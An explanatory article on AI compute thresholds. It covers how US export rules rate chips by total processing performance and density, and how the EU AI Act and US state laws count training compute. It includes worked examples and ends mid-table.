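# Chip performance thresholds for export and training-compute thresholds for AI models

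## What each threshold measures: the speed of a chip and the size of a training run

A compute threshold is a legal limit, in units of calculation, that determines which AI activity a rule covers. Two kinds are in force. US export controls set a limit on how fast a single chip can calculate, and a company needs a government licence to ship a faster chip to certain countries or buyers. Safety laws such as the European Union's AI Act set a limit on how much calculation went into training one AI model, and a developer whose model passes it takes on extra duties.

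The US government uses export controls to limit what rival states, above all China, can build. Since October 2022 it has used them to keep Chinese companies from gathering enough computing power to develop and run the most advanced models. The safety thresholds are meant to identify models that may be dangerous, whoever builds them. The EU applies the same threshold to any developer that offers a model there, whether it is based in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

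The strictest US export controls on data-centre chips apply once a chip's rating reaches 4,800. The rating combines the chip's calculating speed with the length of the numbers it works on. The EU presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

### A rate and a total

An AI model consists largely of a long list of numbers, called parameters. Nearly all the work of making or running the model is multiplying those numbers by other numbers and adding up the results. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for this work. Nvidia's H100, a well-known example, has thousands of small arithmetic units working side by side, far more than an ordinary computer processor has.

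One such arithmetic step is an operation, which engineers usually write as FLOP, for floating-point operation. Floating point is the format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part. FLOP is a quantity, like kilometres, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a rate, like kilometres per hour. People often confuse the two, which matters here because the chip rule uses the rate and the model rule uses the quantity.

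*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) relates chip speed to the size of a training run using the A100, an older Nvidia chip that can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, and a thousand would perform about 1.9 × 10^23. The calculation assumes that every chip runs at its peak rate the whole time, which no real workload achieves, so the true total would be lower.

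Total compute is chip speed times the number of chips times time, so a limit on chip speed does not by itself cap the size of a training run. A developer with chips half as fast can use twice as many or train for twice as long. Slower chips need more electricity and floor space for the same result, and a large group of them is harder to coordinate, so the limit works by making large runs more expensive. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests in its account of the October 2023 rules that the US government tightened its test partly because Chinese companies could train large models on greater numbers of weaker chips.

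The training total does not show which chips were used, how many there were or how long they ran.

Rate thresholds also appear outside export law. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and which is no longer in force, required developers to report models based on the total computation used to train them. It set a separate reporting requirement for computing clusters based on their capacity per second. Heim and Koessler point out that the cluster requirement applied to simply having the hardware, which its owner could use to run models as well as train them.

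### What limits speed at each stage of a model's life

Pre-training comes first and is usually the largest single run. The model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters a little after each batch of predictions. Then, in post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples (fine-tuning), on human judgements of its answers, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Inference is running the finished model to produce output.

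In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning typically used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. They also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's capabilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The 1% figure is now outdated because developers have since put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also blurs the line between training and inference, because the model runs inference each time it attempts a task during training.

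A chip's speed at each stage depends on its memory bandwidth as well as its arithmetic speed. The parameters are stored in memory next to the processor and must move to the arithmetic units before they can be multiplied. Memory bandwidth, measured in gigabytes per second (GB/s), is the rate at which the chip can move them. A large model needs many chips at once, so the speed of the links between chips matters too.

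During pre-training, a chip processes many passages of text together, so it uses each parameter it fetches from memory in a great many multiplications. Arithmetic speed therefore tends to be the limit, provided the memory is reasonably fast. The speed of the links between chips also matters, because thousands of chips must combine their adjustments before the next step can start, and their arithmetic units stand idle while they wait. For this reason, the first US chip controls, in October 2022, included a test of link speed. Nvidia then designed chips with slower links for the Chinese market. According to CSET, the US government decided that such chips could still offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and it dropped the link test a year after introducing it.

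The second half of inference is different. When a user submits a long prompt, the chip can process it in parallel, and arithmetic is again the limit. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters again for each token.

A hypothetical model with 30 billion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, occupies 60 GB. A chip with a memory bandwidth of 2,000 GB/s can read the whole model about 33 times a second, so it can write at most 33 tokens a second for a single user. Each token needs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 2 trillion operations a second. That is less than 1% of the A100's arithmetic speed. Operators can use more of a chip's arithmetic speed by serving many users together, so that each reading of the parameters produces tokens for all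 of them. However, the chip must also read each conversation's stored history for every new token, which reduces the gain.

Chris McGuire concludes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that training needs both high calculating speed and high memory bandwidth, while bandwidth often matters more for inference. An export test based only on calculating speed will therefore track a chip's usefulness for pre-training fairly well and its usefulness for inference rather badly. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has modest calculating speed but fast memory, so such a test understates its usefulness for inference.

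### Why the length of a number matters

Computers store a number as a string of bits, each a zero or a one. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, and an 8-bit number only 256. The 8-bit number is less precise, but it takes up half the memory and bandwidth, and the circuits that multiply 8-bit numbers are smaller, so a designer can fit more of them on a chip. Many accelerators perform about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. Developers use shorter numbers when the model still works well enough with them, which is more often the case in inference than in training.

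A chip therefore has several speeds, one for each format, and a figure in FLOP/s means little without the bit length. The export rating multiplies speed by bit length. The manufacturer calculates this product for every format the chip supports and takes the highest result, as CSET explains. A chip that does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long gets the same score, so the seller gains nothing by switching formats.

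The training count has no such correction, at least as Heim and Koessler define it. It includes integer and floating-point operations and counts them equally, whatever their bit length. A developer who moves a run from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on a chip that works twice as fast in the shorter format will record up to twice as many operations in the same week, for about the same money. The higher count does not show whether the resulting model is more capable.

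Export ratings also leave out the advantage of supporting shorter number formats. McGuire notes that Nvidia's H200 supports 8-bit floating-point numbers and the later Blackwell chips also support 4-bit ones, whereas Huawei's best chips in late 2025 had native support for neither. Short formats speed up inference in particular, but the rating multiplies speed by the length of the format, which cancels that gain. He therefore thinks comparisons by rating understate the American lead. McGuire is arguing for keeping the controls, and this point helps his case, but the difference in supported formats can be checked in published specifications.

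### How an export licence works

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department list controlled items and require licences for them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this work. Its authority covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

A seller begins by comparing the chip with the entries in the control list. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips. A chip that meets the entry's technical description does not automatically need a licence, because that depends on the destination and on the buyer, including where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters. CSET illustrated this with one product, the H100, under the 2023 rules:

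- For a buyer in China, the government would probably refuse a licence.
- For an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, it would probably refuse too.
- For a subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud in Saudi Arabia, it would probably grant one.
- For a Tencent subsidiary in Germany, officials would decide on the particulars.

Those outcomes follow from the review policy, which is the position officials start from when they receive an application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives a strong enough reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the facts without a presumed answer. When the government moved one group of chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it forecast 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.

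That change came in January 2026, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It covers chips within set limits on calculating speed and memory bandwidth, including Nvidia's H200. To get case-by-case review, the seller must certify, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer because of the sale and that the Chinese buyer screens who uses the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test samples of the shipment. Applications still face a presumption of denial if they lack the certification or a commitment to supply it before export. The same presumption applies to re-exports of these chips to China from a third country and to applications for Chinese subsidiaries abroad, so Tencent's German subsidiary was worse off under this rule than in CSET's example.

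The sources disagree on whether the export ban includes a memory bandwidth test. McGuire describes the ban as applying to chips that exceed a threshold for either calculating speed or memory bandwidth. CSET's account of the 2023 control-list entry lists only total performance, performance per unit of chip area, and whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. The January 2026 rule does use bandwidth, but to determine which of the two review policies applies to a licence application. McGuire's version is best read as a simplification.

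In 2023, officials gave a military purpose for the controls. CSET quotes the bureau's concern about chips that could train frontier models for uses such as automatic target recognition and missile guidance. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a broader aim since 2022 of limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power for frontier models "for military and civilian purposes". The broader description fits the chip thresholds better, because a chip that can train a model for target recognition can also train a commercial chatbot, and a speed threshold does not distinguish between the two uses.

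The latest addition depends somewhat more on how chips are used. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, extends licensing to chips for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies because the Bureau judges that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

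### What follows when a model passes a training threshold

A developer whose model passes a training threshold may still finish, release and sell it, but must meet additional requirements. Under the EU AI Act, the provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, and report serious incidents. Other laws and bills add publication requirements. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes bills then under consideration in Illinois and New York that would require frontier developers to write and publish a safety framework, a document on how they handle the most severe risks, and to undergo yearly outside audits. New York has since passed its bill.

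The word "presumption" has different effects in the two regimes. An exporter who faces a presumption of denial usually loses the sale. A provider whose model is presumed to pose systemic risk under EU rules takes on a set of obligations, but may try to show the Commission that the model does not pose such a risk.

The literature largely agrees that a training-compute threshold should open an inquiry and should not decide whether a project may go ahead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reasons that regulators care about risk, that a model's capabilities are an imperfect guide to risk, and that the amount of compute used in training is a less direct guide still. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls this function "pre-selecting". The link between training compute and capability rests on scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall in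 a regular way as developers use more computation to train it.

Heim and Koessler defend training compute, an indirect measure of risk, mostly on practical grounds. Developers can calculate it easily, an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets, and because it rises with the cost of training, small companies mostly stay below the threshold. They concede that a threshold will include some harmless models and miss some harmful ones. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist whose 2024 critique they answer, doubts that the measure tracks risk well enough and expects any fixed number to go out of date quickly. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues accept part of that criticism. They call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as the number.

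Training compute also has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before the run begins, when there is no model yet to test for capabilities. The developer multiplies the number of chips it has booked by their speed and by the length of the booking, as in the A100 example.

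## How export rules rate a chip: total processing performance and density

Exporters must rate a chip by the highest speed it could reach in theory, whereas a developer estimating a training run can allow for the speed its chips will reach in practice. The exporter's rating is called total processing performance (TPP). US officials introduced it in October 2023 to replace a similar but vaguer measure. The definitions below come from entry 3A090 of the control list, as given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a February 2025 correction that fixed a mistake in the entry's table of licence requirements and left the formulas unchanged.

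### The two formulas

The rating is a product of three numbers:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third (D = A × B + C). The formula includes a 2 because chip makers customarily count this as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip contains several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

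The exporter must use the chip's theoretical peak speed, which officials assume to be the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. A company therefore cannot advertise one speed and report a lower one on a licence application.

Some chips can also skip multiplications by zero, so their makers can advertise a higher speed for "sparse" data, which contains many zeros. The rating uses the speed on dense data, where the chip performs every multiplication.

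The other formula relates the rating to the size of the chip:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, and one chip may contain several. The applicable area is the total area, in square millimetres, of all the logic dies with non-planar transistors. Such transistors stand up from the surface of the silicon, and CSET notes that they are typical of manufacturing processes of about 16 nanometres and below. According to CSET, a Commerce Department official clarified in November 2023 that exporters should count the whole logic die, including the memory caches on it, but not the separate memory stacks beside it.

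### Rating the H200

Nvidia's H200 can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on dense data. Each multiply-accumulate step counts as two operations, so this is 494.75 MacTOPS, and the rating is

2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

An exporter can calculate total processing performance by multiplying the chip's advertised speed on dense data by the bit length, because the maker has already counted each multiply-accumulate step as two operations. The usual mistake is to treat the brochure's 989.5 as the MacTOPS figure and double it again.

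The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports on the November 2026 data-centre rule, which sets a limit of 12 million TPP across all of a data centre's relevant chips. It cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. As a rough check on the chips' ratings, that works out at about 16,000 TPP per chip.

At 8 bits the H200 performs about twice as many operations per second as at 16 bits, roughly 1,979 trillion, so its rating is the same (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). Similarly, the control-list entry notes that a chip can reach the 4,800 threshold with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

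A chip's 16-bit and 8-bit results match only when its speed doubles as the length halves. Suppose a chip performs 100 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 300 trillion at 8 bits. Its 16-bit result is 1,600 (100 × 16) and its 8-bit result is 2,400 (300 × 8), and the higher one counts. A chip designed for short formats can therefore be rated higher than its 16-bit speed would suggest, even if the buyer intends to work at 16 bits.

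The rating does not depend on a chip's memory. Entry 3A090 has a separate paragraph on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. That paragraph covers memory with a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre of its package or stack, but only if a company ships the memory separately. It does not cover memory already packaged with a processor whose main function is calculation, so the memory inside an H200 does not affect how an exporter classifies the chip.

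### The 2022 test, the A800 and the H800

Entry 3A090 first appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It covered a chip only if the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, was at least 4,800 and the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. The data rate was the total in both directions across all the chip's connections, excluding those to its working memory.

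The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a rating of 4,992, only 4% above the threshold. The H100's rating is more than three times the threshold.

The entry covered a chip only if both its calculating speed and its link speed were high enough, so Nvidia needed to lower only one of them. For the Chinese market, it made the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links but essentially the same 16-bit arithmetic speed. CSET describes the redesign as legal, and the text of the rule supports that reading, because the entry did not cover a chip with links below 600 GB/s, however fast it calculated. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, later trained a well-known model on H800s.

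The 2022 measure also gave exporters trouble because it did not define an operation clearly. Its notes included "bit-manipulation" as well as integer and floating-point arithmetic, and one company asked whether the term could cover any data processing, such as that done by a network router. Officials replied that they had not meant the controls to cover telecommunications equipment. Another commenter pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition of an operation either.

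The 2022 notes also created a problem by defining bit length as the longest of any input or output. Chips that multiply 8-bit numbers commonly keep the running total in 32 bits so that it does not overflow. Under a literal reading, an exporter could have rated such a chip as though it worked at 32 bits, multiplying its score by four. Under the current definition, bit length depends only on the numbers being multiplied, and a single operation, the multiply-accumulate, replaces the earlier list.

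### Why officials added density

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the entry and left out the link-speed condition. In a published reply to industry comments, the Bureau said it was keeping the condition, but the control text does not include it.

Removing the limit on interconnect speed brought the H800 under control at once, because its processing speed alone put it above the 4,800 threshold. But buyers could still use more chips with lower ratings, since three chips rated 1,600 have the same theoretical speed as one rated 4,800. CSET explains that lowering the threshold to 1,600 would also have caught discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips. Officials did not want to control those, so they used density to separate the modern chips from the old ones.

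Density is useful here because cutting a design into smaller pieces does not change it. A hypothetical modern chip with a rating of 8,000 on an 800-square-millimetre die has a density of 10. A quarter-sized version would have a rating of 2,000 on 200 square millimetres, so its density would still be 10. An older chip might need the full 800 square millimetres to reach 2,000, for a density of 2.5. The quarter-sized chip and the older chip have the same rating, but the smaller one is the better buy for anyone assembling many of them, because it usually costs less to make and uses less electricity for the same work.

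The 2023 rule set the following thresholds, which the February 2025 text repeats. They apply in full to data-centre chips. Paragraph "a" covers the chips of greatest concern, and paragraph "b" covers less powerful chips that, in the Bureau's view, a well-funded developer could still use to train large AI systems.

| TPP | Performance density | Position of a data-centre chip |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
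| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Below 1.6 | Outside both |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Below 3.2 | Outside both |
| Below 1,600 | Any | Outside both |

Under these thresholds, the quarter-sized chip in the example falls in 3A090.a and the old chip falls outside the entry. The density that triggers control is lower for faster chips (1.6 above a rating of 2,400 and 3.2 below that), so an old, inefficient design avoids control only if it is also fairly slow.

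The 2023 rule created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, or NAC, for chips in 3A090.b. A company shipping such a chip to China notifies the government at least 25 days beforehand, and officials can then object. CSET calls this an expedited licence.

A manufacturer can still avoid the rule by dividing a design into small enough chips. A data-centre chip with a total processing performance below 1,600 falls outside the entry at any density, and ten chips rated 1,599 together slightly exceed one H200. Mounting them on one circuit board does not avoid the rule, because exporters must calculate both figures for the whole board, as CSET explains. The same applies to chiplets, small dies that a manufacturer joins in one package. The buyer would have to connect ten separate boards, and the slower links between chips would delay training.

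A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers and circuit boards that contain a 3A090 chip, so that exporters cannot avoid the controls by putting the chip inside a larger machine. One company asked the Bureau to exempt civilian machines that hold only one such chip. The Bureau refused, saying exporters could use the exemption to get around the controls. Among computers, 4A090 covers only general-purpose ones, so the Bureau does not classify equipment such as network security appliances and DNA sequencing machines there.

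The destinations that require a licence have changed more often than the performance thresholds. The 2022 rule applied to China, and a year later officials extended it to several dozen more countries. By early 2025, the control list required a licence to export 3A090.a chips to any destination. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the November 2026 rule replaced that worldwide requirement with narrower ones.

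### Gaming cards and the data-centre test

Graphics cards in gaming computers do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips, and the fastest have ratings in the thousands. If the thresholds in the table applied to them, American companies would need permission to sell a growing share of consumer products in China. The entry therefore exempts any chip with a rating below 4,800 that its maker has neither designed nor marketed for data centres. The Bureau said it wanted to keep fixed thresholds from covering more consumer chips as the chips improved.

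Exporters have to judge a chip's design and marketing separately. According to CSET, officials and compliance lawyers look for hardware that only a data centre would need, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and for public material, such as a press release or datasheet, that offers the chip for data centres. Either is enough for the chip to count as a data-centre chip, so one with such a socket would count even if its maker never advertised it for data centres.

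Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a total processing performance above 4,800. A data-centre chip with that rating would need a full licence for China, but a gaming card qualifies for the NAC exception and needs only the notification. In CSET's examples, a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam or a ByteDance subsidiary in Britain could buy the same card without a licence or notification. Nvidia has since made a cut-down version, the RTX 4090D.

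The exemption leaves a gap for inference. A gaming card rated 4,000 needs no licence under 3A090, whatever its density, and a buyer could install a thousand such cards in a server hall. Without fast links, the cards would be poor at training a large model together, but each could still answer users' questions with a model small enough to fit on it. Officials were thinking mainly of training when they wrote the exemption, and in the same document they asked industry to suggest finer limits for chips that "would not raise concerns" about training large AI systems.

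### When an ordinary processor crosses the line

A central processing unit, or CPU, is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's operating system and most of its programs. The control-list entry gives examples of the chips it covers, including graphics processors and chips for neural networks, but not CPUs. A separate entry, with much lower limits and an anti-terrorism purpose, mentions CPUs. In a later analysis, CSET infers from this difference that officials either did not intend the AI chip controls to cover CPUs or did not expect CPUs to reach the limits for some years.

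The entry also covers types of chip not listed among its examples, and some CPUs have reached its thresholds. CSET examined more than 900 AI chip products, including CPUs with AI features. Three versions of the Tachyum Prodigy and Tesla's D1 appeared to need a full licence for China, and 13 of Intel's Xeon data centre processors appeared to fall into the NAC category. Designers had been adding units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so that a server could run an AI model without sending the data to a separate accelerator.

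CPU makers seldom publish the processing speed used in the formula, so CSET calculated it by multiplying operations per core per clock cycle, the number of cores and the clock speed. The result depends heavily on the choice of clock speed, because processors have a base speed and a higher "boost" speed that they can reach temporarily.

A hypothetical CPU has 60 cores, each performing 2,000 8-bit operations per cycle. At a boost speed of 3 billion cycles per second, it performs 360 trillion operations per second, which multiplied by 8 bits gives a rating of 2,880. At a base speed of 2 billion, the rating is 1,920. If its logic dies measure 1,200 square millimetres, the densities are 2.4 and 1.6. The processor falls under 3A090.b if rated at its boost speed, but outside 3A090 if rated at its base speed.

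CSET used the boost speed at which all cores run together, where the maker published one. This fits the requirement to use the theoretical maximum, but CSET asked the government to settle the point because companies were having to decide for themselves. CSET also expected Intel and AMD to avoid the problem by switching off the matrix units in processors for China. Such a change may be permanent or easy to reverse. Intel disabled a similar feature on a 2021 consumer processor, first through microcode, a layer of low-level software on the chip, and later by physically altering the hardware.

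### The case for a line on each chip, and the trouble with it

A seller can calculate a chip's rating before shipping it, using the maker's specifications and without knowing what the buyer plans to do. This is especially useful for sales to China, where the government encourages civilian companies and the military to share technology. The Bureau says that this makes it much harder for exporters to identify sales that will serve only civilian purposes.

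A chip's rating depends only on the chip, so a seller can work it out without knowing how the buyer will use it. The rules on supercomputers, by contrast, depend on the buyer's use. Since 2022, exporters have needed a licence to supply many kinds of parts for a Chinese supercomputer, defined as a system that can perform at least 100 million billion 64-bit operations per second (or twice that at 32 bits) within a given volume. One company complained that a customer could own a smaller computer when it ordered the parts and quietly enlarge it later.

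Outsiders can also check the ratings. CSET did this for hundreds of products using datasheets and news articles, but it could not find the die area of every chip, which is needed to calculate density.

Specifications are much less useful to a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. CSET reported in 2023 that foundries had no technology for finding a chip's TPP or density in a customer's design files and relied mainly on the customer's word. Officials first told foundries to investigate any design that combined high-bandwidth memory with more than 50 billion transistors. By early 2025 the entry contained a stronger safeguard, requiring foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a. A foundry could overcome the presumption with a statement from a designer the government had approved or authorised or, under certain conditions, by showing that the finished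 chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrowed these options for chips from other designers.

Manufacturers design chips to fall just below a fixed threshold, which is the usual objection to having one. CSET lists Nvidia's A800, H800, H20, L20, L2 and RTX 4090D, as well as special versions of three Intel products, and says the companies made them by disabling some of the computing cores or the links between chips.

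When a maker designs a chip to fall just below a threshold, how much this weakens the controls depends on what the maker gave up. Nvidia gave up little besides link speed in the H800, so Chinese buyers received a chip that officials considered almost as good for training as the H100. Since October 2023, makers of data-centre chips have had to reduce calculating speed, which the government wants to limit. Selling a chip slowed to just below the threshold therefore complies with the purpose of the rule as well as its wording, provided that calculating speed is what the buyer needs.

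The density lines also make this kind of redesign expensive. Switching off cores doesn't shrink the die, so density falls in proportion to the rating. An 800-square-millimetre die with its rating cut to 4,799 has a density of 6.0 and remains in 3A090.a. Cutting the rating to 2,399 lowers the density to 3.0 and takes the chip outside the entry, but the maker is then using a large, costly die for a modest amount of computing power. Nvidia used this method to bring the H20's rating to 2,368, just below the 2,400 line.

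Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. The 4,800 threshold dates from 2022, when it was just below the A100's rating, and the H200's rating is more than three times as high. As American chips improve, the threshold leaves Chinese buyers further behind, and American companies can sell a smaller share of their products in China. CSET wrote in 2023 that the Biden administration expected to update the rules every year, but the February 2025 text still had the performance thresholds of October 2023.

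## How safety rules count a training run

Cumulative training compute is the total number of operations a developer uses to make a model, across every stage that the law includes. An exporter can take a chip's rating from a datasheet, but a developer has to work out a model's total from the records of many jobs. These include the main pre-training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and perhaps the use of other models to write some of the training text. Including different jobs gives different totals, so the result depends on what each law counts.

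### Which operations count

Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations of "cumulative" computation. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by a model) as examples of what belongs in the total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

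The Commission gives the example of a provider that generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10. The compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the provider could not have picked the best 10 without the rest. Compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download does not count, since a provider may be unable to tell that data apart from other public text.

The Commission also lets providers leave out:

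- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), which test the model without improving it;
- research and failed experiments that contribute only what the staff learned from them;
- the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the provider uses to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning;
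- calculations that the chips repeat to save memory.

California's SB 53 has a shorter list. Its threshold of 10^26 covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The table applies both lists to a hypothetical developer.

| Job | Operations | EU guidelines | California |
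|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 × 10^24 | Count | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2.0 × 10^24 | Count | Counts |
| Unpublished synthetic data, with discarded samples | 1.5 × 10^24 | Count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | 3.0 × 10^24 | Leave out | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests | 0.5 × 10^24 | Leave out | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model | 0.2 × 10^24 | Leave out | Not mentioned |

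The developer's chips performed 1.42 × 10^25 operations in all. The EU total is 1.05 × 10^25, just over the threshold, and would be 0.9 × 10^25 without the synthetic data. How experiments are treated can also change the result. A failed run's compute doesn't count if the staff discard the run, but the Commission expects them to include it if they use the run's weights as the starting point for the next one.

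The Commission's annex does not mention reinforcement learning by name, but the general rule and the example of the 100 samples both suggest that a provider should count all the model's attempts at a task, including the failures.

The Illinois definition is close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as covering the original run and any material modifications to a preceding model. The 2023 US executive order gave less detail. It applied to models "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* found it unclear whether that included fine-tuning. The paper proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, based on an estimate that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant performance gain, about 2%, when it reaches 14.4% of that compute.

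### Estimating the total before and after release

The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. A provider can work from its use of chips, which requires an estimate of their utilisation, or from the design of the model. For a large language model in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the second method uses a simple approximation:

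training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: about two to process the token and about four to calculate how the parameter should change. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU threshold of 10^25.

The 30% margin is wide enough to put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it. A provider could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 for a model whose true total was 1.1 × 10^25. The provider must document its assumptions, so officials can at least check how it reached the figure.

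Providers have to estimate a model's training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If they expect it to pass 10^25 operations, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. Otherwise they must keep tracking the total, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model from the start of that run as work on the same model. Suppose a provider releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and adds 2.5 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning the following year. The total then passes the threshold, and the provider must notify the Commission even though the model is already on sale.

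### The lower European line and the rule for modifiers

The AI Act also places lighter duties on providers of every general-purpose model, and the Commission uses training compute to identify these models too. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. Providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models can skip some of the documentation unless their model poses systemic risk.

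The Commission allows exceptions to its threshold of 10^23 operations in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, because it can do just one kind of task. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations can count as one if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

The 10^23 threshold comes from a recital that treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general-purpose. To convert this into operations, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. The smallest model is above the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 operations, while the largest is below it at 7.5 × 10^22, because the smallest was trained on about eleven times as many tokens. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead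 of 2 August deadline* (2025), the Commission had proposed 10^22 in its public consultation. It raised the threshold after deciding that the examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it did not want to cover.

Below the systemic-risk threshold, providers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. Compute used to generate synthetic data therefore counts towards the 10^25 threshold but not the 10^23 threshold, so one model can have two official totals.

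A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would treat large and small models differently. If the modifier doesn't know the original total and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other.

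Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. A company that fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^24 takes on no duties as a provider. A company that uses 1.1 × 10^25 becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must itself notify the Commission. For models without systemic risk, a new provider only has to document its modification and the data it used.

Fine-tuning that uses a fifth of the original compute therefore adds to the total if the original provider does it, but has no effect if an outsider does. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high one-third threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without extra duties. The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications currently reach it and says the rule is mainly meant for the future.

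California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered fine-tuning of a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

### Six instruments, their numbers and their status

The table gives the position in late 2026. The row for the EU AI Act includes its lower line.

| Instrument | Training compute above | What follows | Revenue test | Status |
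|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Reports to the government, including safety-test results | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^23 for general-purpose models; 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | Documentation; above 10^25 also notice, evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and security | None | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
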